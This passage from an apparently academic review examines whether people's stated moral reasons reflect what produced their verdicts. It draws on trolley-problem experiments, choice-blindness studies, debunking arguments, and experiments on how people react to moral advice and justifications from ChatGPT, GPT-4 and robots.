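The second pair removed most of these differences. In both stories, a man can throw a switch to send a train onto a looped side track like Thomson's. In Ned's story, a heavy man on the side track would stop the train. In Oscar's, a heavy object would stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. The train would hit a man in either story, but only Ned needs it to hit him in order to stop it. 56% thought it permissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 72% thought so for Oscar. The gap appeared in every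 age, sex, education and religious group large enough to test.

The researchers then asked people who had judged a pair of cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories as the basis of the verdicts, even one that seemed morally trivial. Of the 597 responses for the standard pair, they set aside 267 that were blank or added assumptions to the story, and found only 30% of the remaining 330 sufficient. Many of the other respondents cited a gut feeling, or defended the switch because it saved more lives and condemned the shove because killing is wrong, without noticing that each argument would also apply to the other case. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them gave a sufficient explanation.

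The 30% depends heavily on the researchers' decision to set aside 267 answers. An answer could be disqualified for assuming that a man's body could not stop a train, though anyone who believes this has an excellent reason to object to the shove. The share of the 597 with a sufficient explanation would have ranged from about 17%, if all the excluded answers had counted as failures, to about 61%, if all had counted as successes. The higher figure is certainly too high, since some answers were blank, but Royzman's students also disbelieved details of a story they were given, and apparently did so sincerely.

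The results for Ned and Oscar look more striking but rest on fewer people. Hardly anyone judged the two differently in one sitting, so Hauser and colleagues wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and asked them about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. After exclusions, only 23 explanations remained, and three of them were sufficient. The long gap is also a problem because people's moral verdicts change over time, and Rehren (2020) found that changes of mind about reasons did not easily explain this. Some of the 68 may have answered differently only because they were asked on a different day, in which case they had no hidden principle to report.

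*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments at sites around the world, tested both pairs again. For the standard pair, 71% of participants said turning the train was permissible and 17% said the shove was. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.35, about half the original 2.50 but still very large for a psychology experiment. The effect was only slightly smaller among people who already knew the trolley problem (1.20) than among those who did not (1.47).

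Klein and colleagues asked for verdicts but not justifications, so they did not retest the claim that people cannot explain their verdicts. The standard pair also cannot show that people follow the doctrine of double effect, because the shove differs from the switch in too many other ways. The replication of Ned and Oscar is better evidence that they do, with a gap of 64% to 53% and a d of 0.25, compared with 0.34 in the original. *Many Labs 2* therefore makes it very likely that the difference between means and side effect influences some people's verdicts, though most people seem to judge Ned and Oscar alike. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports similar results from two experiments in Hong Kong and the United States, in which people judged harm less severely when it was a by-product.

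### Some principles are easier to state than others

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used the same method to compare three principles. They gave 332 people 32 short stories and asked them to rate how permissible each act or omission was on a seven-point scale. The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle, and in 17 pairs the average verdicts differed significantly in the predicted direction. The participants then explained why they had judged the two stories in some pairs differently. The table gives an example of each type of pair and the percentage of explanations of each kind.

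| Principle | Example | Adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar; Jeff lets him drop | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it | Frank pushes the man; Evan uses the lever | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Evan drops the man to slow the boxcar; Dennis diverts the boxcar with a lever that also drops a man in its path | 32% | 22% | 17% |

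People could usually explain why they judged a harmful action more harshly than a harmful omission. They could seldom explain why they judged harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. Their ability to explain judgements that depended on physical contact fell in between, and some people rejected the contact principle as soon as they had worked it out. One of them admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man.

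The intention pairs may have been at a disadvantage because the average verdicts in most of them differed by only about a quarter or half of a point, and someone who answers a little carelessly will often rate two similar stories differently by accident. Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of the difference and still found that the three principles differed. They also checked whether people who blamed a slip, or something that was not in the story, were telling the truth. Slips should be equally common for every principle, but people gave such explanations after 9% of their verdicts on intention and contact pairs and 5% of those on action pairs, so at least some of the explanations were probably invented.

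An adequate explanation is weaker evidence of how a person reached a verdict than an inadequate one. A person who cannot state a principle presumably did not reason from it consciously. A person who can state it may have reasoned from it, or she may have noticed the difference by comparing the two stories afterwards. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. Even so, the results count against any general claim about stated reasons. Whether a committee member's reason will predict her next vote, for example, may depend on which kind of reason it is.

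### Defending answers they never gave

People in the trolley studies defended their own verdicts, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to make people defend verdicts they had not reached. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements on topical issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

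The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now saw her mark beside the statement that it should be permitted to. The researchers asked each participant to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

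Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, either on the spot or when researchers questioned them afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had, at least once, argued for a reversed answer, against their own view. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

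The reasons these people gave in defence of monitoring email cannot have produced their original verdict against it. They presumably believed what they were saying, which makes this the clearest evidence that a sincere and fluent justification need not report the basis of a verdict. They need not have made the reasons up, though. Monitoring email has some advantages, and a person who opposes it on balance probably knows the main arguments for it. She could cite real pro tanto reasons and be wrong only in thinking that they had moved her.

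The experiment is also a problem for Haidt. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had a strong gut feeling about each issue, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them. Many participants may have had no settled verdict on such complicated questions and worked one out from the mark on the page. Some others may have accepted the reversed view out of politeness, since an interviewer had just asked them to confirm it, but participants had several chances to object later and many seemed genuinely surprised. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't notice the alteration, so they evidently kept some trace of their original verdict, though they could not have described it.

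### Does thinking about reasons change verdicts?

The trolley cases are unfamiliar, and their designers made the relevant differences hard to spot. People may know more about their reasons in situations they have been in themselves. Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024), in *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*, studied cheating at university. They first asked 60 American undergraduates about the last time they had done something that could count as cheating. The students generally did not make excuses; 42% said they had thought it wrong at the time, and 68% thought so by the interview. Sixty other students then read accounts of these incidents. They mentioned similar reasons for and against, but their verdicts matched the original student's only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

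The third study tested whether the reasons mattered. Some students had excused a cheat because he had worked hard on the assignment, so the researchers rewrote the story to make him lazy and showed it to new participants. If such reasons are mere inventions, changing the facts behind them should not, on average, change the verdicts. Waltzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning is central to moral judgement. Their method can establish only the slightly weaker claim that students can name features that affect how students in general judge cheating. Intuition could respond to hard work as readily as reasoning could, so the method does not show whether the reasoning came before the verdict, though this hardly matters for predicting the next one.

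Other experimenters have tried to change the reasoning itself. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave some participants puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and found that this made them more willing to sacrifice one person for several in the dilemmas that followed. One puzzle of this type says that two nurses need two minutes to measure the blood pressure of two patients, and asks how long 200 nurses need for 200 patients. (The answer is two minutes.)

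In the second experiment of "Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment" (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), participants read a story about sibling incest, like that of Julie and Mark, with an argument defending the siblings. The weak argument was that incest would add to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding causes birth defects, so disgust was no guide to a case with reliable contraception. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had to stop and think about it before answering, as one would expect if they were following the argument.

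Neither finding has held up well. Herec and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the second experiment twice with Czech students, and published their plans in advance. Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor two minutes' thought made any difference. Among 717, the strong argument did slightly better, but time to think did not increase its advantage. FORRT's replication database entry, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two more failed replications, at least one of which concerned the puzzles. This line of work now gives little support to the idea that a moment's reflection makes people more open to good arguments or more utilitarian.

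More recent experiments suggest that thinking about reasons can shift verdicts in another direction, by making people more sensitive to moral norms. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) separates three explanations that trolley cases do not distinguish. Someone who will not push the man may be obeying a norm against killing, may give little weight to the number of lives saved, or may dislike intervening at all. To separate these, the study used 48 dilemmas that varied the costs and benefits of an action and whether a norm forbade or required it. Someone who mainly cares about norms will reject the forbidden actions and accept the required ones, while someone who dislikes intervening will tend to reject both.

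*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In each, people told to think about their reasons paid more attention to norms than people told to go with their intuitions. Thinking about their intuitions did not have this effect, and the extra time people took did not explain it. The effects on attention to consequences were inconsistent. So searching for reasons seems to alter verdicts, at least when people do it before answering. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, and people may have paid more attention to norms simply because "do not lie" is easier to put into words than a calculation of costs and benefits.

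Reasons have much less effect once people have decided. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in a dilemma and then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds a little more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but most kept their original choice whatever they read. They also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. This suggests bias but is not conclusive, because someone who had already weighed the reasons properly would also find those on her own side better and have no cause to change her mind.

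Longer exposure to an argument can have more effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. The share then fell to 45% in the meat group and did not change in the charity group.

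A second trial by the same three philosophers involved 730 students, half of whom also watched factory-farm footage. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no difference. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while it stayed constant in a comparison group. The footage may also have affected what students bought, and either trial could partly reflect the influence of classmates or a persuasive teaching assistant. But students who only wanted to please their teachers had no reason to change what they bought. These trials are the best evidence here that hearing reasons can change what people think and do.

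Haidt's model may explain why the arguments worked better for meat than for incest, since many students probably had no strong intuition about factory farming to defend. He would add that the article worked by triggering sympathy for animals. The trials cannot rule this out, but an argument that directs someone's sympathy to something she had overlooked has still given her a reason, even if she also feels something.

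### Debunking a verdict by finding its cause

If experiments can reveal what produces a verdict, they might also show that it deserves less confidence. Suppose a hospital committee discovers that it nearly always chooses the patient whose file is on top. Its members would stop trusting those verdicts, however good the reasons in the minutes. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer apply the same thought to the footbridge, Singer in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) and Greene in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) and later work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

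1. Most people think it permissible to throw the switch and wrong to push the man.
2. Pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic emotional response that throwing a switch does not, and this response produces the different verdicts.
3. The response depends on whether the harm is up close and forceful.
4. Whether a harm is up close and forceful is not in itself a reason for thinking it worse, and on reflection nobody would accept it as one.
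5. If a feature that is no reason for a verdict produces the verdict, then people's confidence in the verdict is not evidence that it is correct.
6. So the widespread conviction that pushing is wrong does not support the claim that it is wrong.
7. Moral theories that rely on such convictions lose that support too, and the principles philosophers offer to explain them are probably post hoc justifications.

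Both authors think this helps utilitarianism. Patil and colleagues (2021) summarize Greene's dual-process theory as attributing the verdict against pushing to automatic emotion and the verdict for saving more lives to deliberate reasoning.

The evidence for the second and third steps is mixed. In an experiment Greene and colleagues published in 2009, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. This strongly supports the claim that muscular force matters. But Greene and colleagues also found that force made a difference only when the man's death was a means of saving the others. Ned and Oscar both throw switches, so force cannot explain why people judge them differently. At least part of the response seems to depend on the distinction between means and side effects, which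 many philosophers do accept as a reason.

The link between reflection and utilitarian verdicts is also weaker than it once looked. Besides the failed replications of Paxton's work, Byrd and Conway found in *Not all who ponder count costs* that people who do well on reflective arithmetic problems lean towards utilitarian verdicts, but those who do well on reflective logic problems show stronger tendencies towards both utilitarian and deontological verdicts. Ng's participants became more attentive to norms when they thought about their reasons. If these findings hold, calling deontological verdicts emotional and utilitarian ones reasoned is a poor way to choose between them.

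Selim Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), objects, much as Bedke does, that the fourth step is a moral claim and that the conclusion depends entirely on it. A person who accepts that claim can dismiss the difference between pushing and switching without evidence about anyone's brain. Greene can answer that the experiments are still needed to show that people respond to force, since hardly anyone cites it when defending the verdict in a seminar. His argument needs the moral claim to be uncontroversial, as it plainly is in the case of the committee's pile of files.

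The footbridge case is less clear. Cushman and colleagues found that people gave an adequate explanation for 60% of the contact pairs, nearly always by citing the principle under test, so many people do offer contact as a reason when asked. Others withdrew that reason once they saw it written down. A defender of Greene would say that the rest would also withdraw it if they thought harder, which may be right, but nobody has shown it.

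A crude trigger can be a useful sign of something that matters. A smoke alarm reacts to particles that are not dangerous in themselves, but people are right to leave the building when it sounds. Shoving someone is usually an assault, so alarm at a shove might be a fairly reliable guide to wrongdoing. Greene's argument therefore needs the further claim that the alarm is unreliable in this kind of case. Greene thinks that automatic responses work best in familiar situations and badly in new ones, and footbridges with runaway trolleys are unfamiliar. This supports his argument about trolley cases, but it gives people no reason to distrust their horror at ordinary violence.

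Even if the whole argument succeeds, it removes one source of support for the view that pushing is wrong and does not show that pushing is permissible. Thomson could still be right that shoving the man infringes his rights, and Moschella that it treats him unfairly, but neither could then rely on the feeling that pushing is wrong. Utilitarians need a starting point as well. Singer thinks it is a rational intuition that five deaths are worse than one, and that no quirk of our evolution explains this intuition away. His opponents agree that five deaths are worse, but deny that this settles whether one may kill someone to prevent them. To settle that, Singer needs a further premise, which is open to the same sort of scrutiny.

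Debunking is therefore most useful on a small scale. The participant fooled by the pulled line applied steps 4 to 6 to their own verdict without needing a theory. A committee could do the same if its records showed that patients interviewed before lunch did worse than those interviewed after.

### In defence of reasons that come afterwards

Fiery Cushman, one of the psychologists behind the trolley studies, argues in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that post hoc justification can be useful, whereas debunkers treat it as a cover for the real cause. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, without any calculation of which action would best achieve a goal. But they often contain information. A habit may have formed because it worked, and a norm may have survived because it prevented trouble. On Cushman's account, rationalization extracts this information. A person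 acts from habit, works out what beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them.

Suppose a transplant nurse feels uneasy whenever a patient comes to appointments alone. When asked why, she says that such patients may have nobody to help them with their medication after the operation. She had never thought this before, so it cannot be what caused her unease. But the belief may still be true, and now that she has put it into words she can check it, tell a colleague, and notice that it does not apply to a patient who comes alone but lives with a sister. Unlike Mill's dyer, who could not convert his handfuls into weights, she has put her judgement in a form that other people can use.

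Rationalizing a habit helps only when the habit contains something worth extracting. The participants in the park were rationalizing a mark that a strip of glue had put beside the wrong sentence, so whatever they learned from it about surveillance did not come from experience. A prejudiced nurse who rationalized her unease about patients from a certain neighbourhood would turn a vague bias into an explicit belief, which could do more damage. Cushman's argument shows why people might benefit on average from justifying themselves after the fact, but anyone assessing a particular justification still has to check it against evidence from outside the habit.

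The philosopher Hanno Sauer defends post hoc reasons in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017). He accepts that moral verdicts are usually automatic and that conscious reasoning usually follows them, but he believes that moral intuitions can be educated by arguments people have heard and criticisms they have accepted. Similarly, an experienced driver brakes without thinking because of lessons and corrections that she once had to think about. Reasoning that follows one verdict can therefore shape the intuition that produces a later one. An experiment that covers only the few seconds around a single verdict would not detect this influence.

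On Sauer's view, a woman who condemns a sexist joke immediately and explains why afterwards need not be inventing her reasons. She may have worked them out years ago, and they may be why the joke now strikes her as wrong. If so, her explanation comes after the verdict but is not a post hoc rationalization, because her reasons helped produce the verdict.

The meat trials fit this picture fairly well, since students kept choosing differently at the counter after the discussion ended. Stanley's experiments fit it less well, although Sauer can reply that one page of arguments is too little to educate an intuition. As with Railton's view, the difficulty is that people also pick up prejudices and may find respectable reasons for them later. Changing the facts is again a better test than asking people for their reasons. If a committee member cites A's test results, and is just as sure of A after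 the laboratory reports that it mixed up the samples, her judgement probably never depended on the results.

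## How people react to the reasons others give

Someone who hears the reasons for a moral verdict may come to agree with it, and may also change her opinion of whoever gave the reasons. Either can happen without the other. For example, Patient B might read a careful letter from the committee about urgency and expected years of life and still believe the committee chose the wrong patient, but trust it more than before.

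The first effect is relevant mainly to the third of the five questions, because a person who adopts a verdict without being moved by the reasons for it has gained little understanding. The second is relevant to the fourth and fifth, because people can learn from a decider's reasons how it regards them, and they also use those reasons to guess what it will decide next time.

### Advice with and without an argument

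Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, cite evidence that people follow analytical advice more readily than intuitive advice, though intuition counts for more on matters of taste. In May 2023 they ran an online experiment to test whether arguments make moral advice more persuasive.

Participants judged whether it is right to push the stranger off the footbridge to save five people. Before judging, they read a question about sacrificing one person to save five, with an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. The answer advised either for or against the sacrifice, and participants saw either the advice with its argument or the advice alone. The researchers told some that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor", which made eight conditions in all. The analysis covers the 1,269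 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push.

| Source and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor: do not push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: do not push | 27% | 23% |

The advice made a large difference, but adding an argument to it had no significant effect in any of the four comparisons, and in three of them the advice alone did slightly better. Each group had only about 160 people, so a single comparison could have missed a difference of several points, but a large benefit from the arguments is unlikely.

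Nobody judged the case without advice, so the experiment did not measure how much each answer changed people's judgements. In *Many Labs 2*, where the question was slightly different, 17% of participants thought the push permissible. This suggests that the advice against pushing did not change most people's judgements and that the advice in favour had most of the effect.

Participants noticed the arguments, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29). The gap was similar for the moral advisor. They thought ChatGPT was less of a moral authority than the advisor (2.28 vs. 2.91), but its advice influenced them about as much. Among those who followed advice that included an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who thought the same words came from an advisor (4.31 vs.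 3.79).

Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalization after the fact. In their view, a moral dilemma is uncomfortable, so people welcome any advice that resolves it, then look for a respectable reason for having followed it. They cannot easily appeal to a chatbot's authority, so they judge its advice plausible instead. This fits the ratings, but the researchers did not measure discomfort or relief. A simpler explanation is that people who expect little from a chatbot may be pleasantly surprised by a competent answer.

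Even the bare advice gave some reason, because anyone who reads that pushing one man will save five already has the main argument for pushing. ChatGPT's extra sentences may have added little. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, described its arguments as well phrased but "not particularly deep". Participants may also have taken either kind of answer as a hint about what the experimenters expected.

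The experiment used a single dilemma and answers from 2022, and ChatGPT has changed since. Krügel and colleagues report that it later stopped taking sides on the trolley dilemma, while *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that its advice on two famous dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next. Better arguments about a choice that people actually face may have more effect. The students who spent 50 minutes discussing the ethics of eating meat changed their views and what they bought. But many participants in the ChatGPT experiment seem to have deferred even when the advice came with reasons that they could have judged for themselves.

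### Trust in whoever gives the reasons

A reason can fail to persuade people and still improve their opinion of whoever gives it. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and colleagues studied robots that must break one social norm to follow another, and so are bound to upset somebody. They compared explanations of why the robot acted with justifications, which also include the norms and values the action upheld. Suppose a care robot tells a patient's daughter about a fall the patient wanted to keep secret. "I detected a fall" would be an explanation. Adding "Your mother's safety matters more than her privacy" would make it a justification.

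Across three experiments with 3,596 participants, a robot's justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. Malle and colleagues conclude that people blame the robot for the act but appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

This reaction is reasonable, because someone who knows that a robot put safety before privacy knows something about what it will do next time, provided that this priority guided its action. But a designer could program a robot to give the same explanation when it had acted for a quite different reason, and an observer who heard only the explanation could not tell.

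People may also be satisfied with less than a justification. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a 2026 experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 4.22 with an explanation and 2.82 without one, and emotional trust averaged 3.60 with an explanation and 2.72 without one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among people who received no explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

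The last two figures are close together, so the participants seem to have been nearly as content with a general account as with reasons specific to the case. This bears on whether the committee owes Patient B the reasons in this particular case or only an account of the general policy. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making the process seem fair, and above all by making people feel that the court respects them. But people can be content without receiving everything they are owed. If the ruling was wrong, an explanation that discourages an appeal does not help the losing party, and trust ratings do not show whether someone understands the ruling or only feels better about it.

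The content of a reason can affect trust too. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked participants to judge people who had given a verdict on the footbridge case. One person approved of pushing because "it is better to save five lives than one", and another rejected it because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants trusted the second person more, both in their ratings and in a trust game, in which a player hands over money and hopes that a partner will return a fair share. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records a successful replication from 2017, and Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, mention several others, including one in 22 countries.

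Everett and colleagues think that people look for partners who will treat them well, and that refusing to sacrifice anyone is a good sign that someone will. In a release on Newswise, Pizarro suggested that people who stick to moral rules are likeable because the rules stress respect for what others want, rather than because people admire strictness. Another comparison in the 2016 paper supports this view, as participants put more trust in someone who respected other people's wishes, even if that meant breaking a moral norm, than in someone who followed rules regardless of the harm.

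The main comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the two people also gave different verdicts. Participants might have distrusted anyone who was willing to push a man off a bridge, whatever he said about it. Better evidence comes from a version in which the person who favoured the sacrifice added that the decision had been very difficult. Participants distrusted him less, although his verdict was the same. He gave no new reason for it, but he showed that he took the reasons against it seriously. The experiments do not show that people who cite rules deserve more trust, because they measured only how others treat them.

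Myers and Everett extended this work to AI in four studies with 2,604 participants. People trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and were especially wary of either kind when it gave utilitarian advice. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human adviser. This caution is sensible in principle, because people who agree on one decision may not agree on the next, but these participants may have been relying on a stereotype of machines.

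### Rating reasons without knowing who wrote them

Researchers can keep such attitudes from affecting how people judge the reasons by hiding who wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. An undergraduate wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced the other. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer each time. They did not mention AI at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that it was involved.

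Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, and their author as more virtuous, though not more compassionate. The preference was consistent but fairly small, with a median of 1.4 for overall quality on a scale where 0 means no preference and 10 means choosing GPT-4 in every pair. The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% answered correctly more than half the time.

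Style may explain some of the preference. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had taken money from a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both object to what the robber did to his victim, but GPT-4's answer sounds more like a textbook. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style. Aharoni and colleagues had tried to limit the effect of style by correcting grammar, deleting phrases such as "in my opinion" and capping the length of GPT-4's answers, which still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. They accept that style and content are hard to separate.

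Undergraduates are also a modest standard for moral reasoning. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) summarizes a more demanding comparison by Dillion and colleagues (2025). People rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of humans. They also rated it higher than advice from *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

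Meincke and colleagues tested whether better-informed readers would agree. They asked 100 members of the public, 69 MBA students, and a small panel of academics and clergy to assess advice on 20 dilemmas from the same column. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. Raters who scored each piece of advice separately found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's, while those who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The public preferred it 60% of the time and the experts 56%, but only 11 experts made these choices, so their slight preference could easily be due to chance.

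A second experiment, with 642 people, tested how much the author's identity matters. Participants who saw only the dilemmas said 72.6% of the time that they would rather have advice from a human expert than from an AI such as ChatGPT. A second group read both the human's advice and GPT-4's, with the true authors marked, and judged the human's more useful 53.2% of the time. Without the labels, the figure was 46.3%, so naming the authors raised the human's share by about seven points. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would want, while the second said which advice was more useful. A person can find a chatbot's advice useful and still prefer to ask a human.

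People's guesses about who wrote a justification may affect how they react to it, even when it has no label. In *A moral Turing test*, a paper with a co-author at Google DeepMind, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 230 people answers to moral and non-moral dilemmas. Each answer gave a verdict and a short justification, which came either from another person or from one of two older OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed the source and said whether they agreed. They received a small bonus for each correct guess, and were right 64% of the time when the answers included those of the earlier model and 71% when they included those of the later one.

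Participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones on dilemmas like the footbridge, in which someone must do harm in person, though the difference was significant only for the newer model. They preferred the human answers when nothing moral was at stake. But they agreed less with answers they believed AI had written, whatever the true source. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, and it appeared for every type of dilemma in the pooled results, though on the footbridge type it was significant only for the older model. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors to disguise them. Participants then found the source harder to detect, but the bias remained.

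Calling this a "bias" assumes that participants' beliefs about who wrote an answer shaped their ratings of it. But participants guessed the source of the same answers they rated, and the researchers did not control what they believed, so someone who disliked an answer may have concluded for that reason that a machine had written it. Participants tended to reject answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", and Garcia and colleagues suggest that they may have expected AI to favour weighing costs and benefits. If so, they were mistaken about these models, which were no more utilitarian than the humans.

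When experiments randomly label moral advice as coming from an AI or a person, the label seems to affect trust more than persuasion. Myers and Everett found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Krügel and colleagues found that people regarded ChatGPT as a lesser authority than a human adviser, but its advice influenced them about as much.

### Persuasive reasons and good reasons

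Readers may like GPT-4's advice at least as much as Appiah's for reasons other than the quality of its reasoning. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah told the researchers that the model was persuasive and had found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Advice that matches what most people already think will appeal to most people. It may well be right, but it would appeal to them just as much if the culture were wrong, as in Huckleberry Finn's town, where the cultural average would have been to turn Jim in.

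The footbridge experiment shows more directly that people can find advice persuasive when it is wrong. ChatGPT advised for the push in some conditions and against it in others, and in every condition most people's verdicts matched the advice. Whichever verdict is right, most people who received the opposite advice reached the wrong one. Aharoni and colleagues similarly fear that people will accept poor moral guidance from models that produce it fluently. They mention the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit" as persuasion without regard for what is true.

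An audience's approval can still be some evidence that a reason is good, if the audience can recognize good reasons and is not responding to something else. The use of an expert panel makes it more plausible that the audience could recognize good reasons, though the panel was small. Garcia and colleagues also found that length, typing errors and the use of the first person influenced guesses about who had written an answer but did not consistently influence agreement with it. This is evidence against explaining agreement by these features of style. Confident tone or moral vocabulary could still have had an effect, and may be what made GPT-4 sound more intelligent than the students.

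A better test would keep the style the same but make the reasoning worse. Researchers could take a well-written argument for giving the kidney to A, change it to attribute one of B's test results to A, and see whether readers who have both patients' files rate it lower. If the ratings stayed the same, they would be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning.

How much an audience's reaction matters also depends on the purpose of the reasons. If the committee owes B an explanation, B's reaction partly determines whether the explanation succeeds, because B has to understand the letter. But B's approval is not enough, since B might also approve of a letter that misstates why the committee chose A.

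## Reasons in shared and official decisions

The members of the hospital committee might all agree that A should have the kidney but disagree about why. The committee then has a verdict, but it is hard to say what its reason is, or whether it needs one. This matters to the fifth question because a shared reason would help predict how the committee will judge the next case. It also matters to the fourth question, what the committee owes the people affected, because the members cannot give B the committee's reasons until they agree on them.

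### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

In the 1970s, the US Congress set up a commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects, including when researchers may use young children or prisoners. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff and described the experience in *Equity and Principles* (1982). Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and six were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Many onlookers expected chaos, and one reportedly joked that the commission would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five.

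The commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including details such as the consent procedures for research with five-year-olds. They took one difficult kind of case at a time and compared it with clearer ones. One of these was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Toulmin told the US Department of Health and Human Services in 2004 that the study had given them an undoubtedly wicked example for comparison. But when the commissioners explained why they supported a recommendation, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

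Toulmin came to doubt that the principles supported the recommendations at all. The commissioners were more certain of the recommendations than of any principle, so citing a principle could not make a recommendation more certain. He suspected that people cite principles mainly to connect a moral judgement with their other beliefs, and that Catholic principles therefore reveal more about Catholicism than about ethics.

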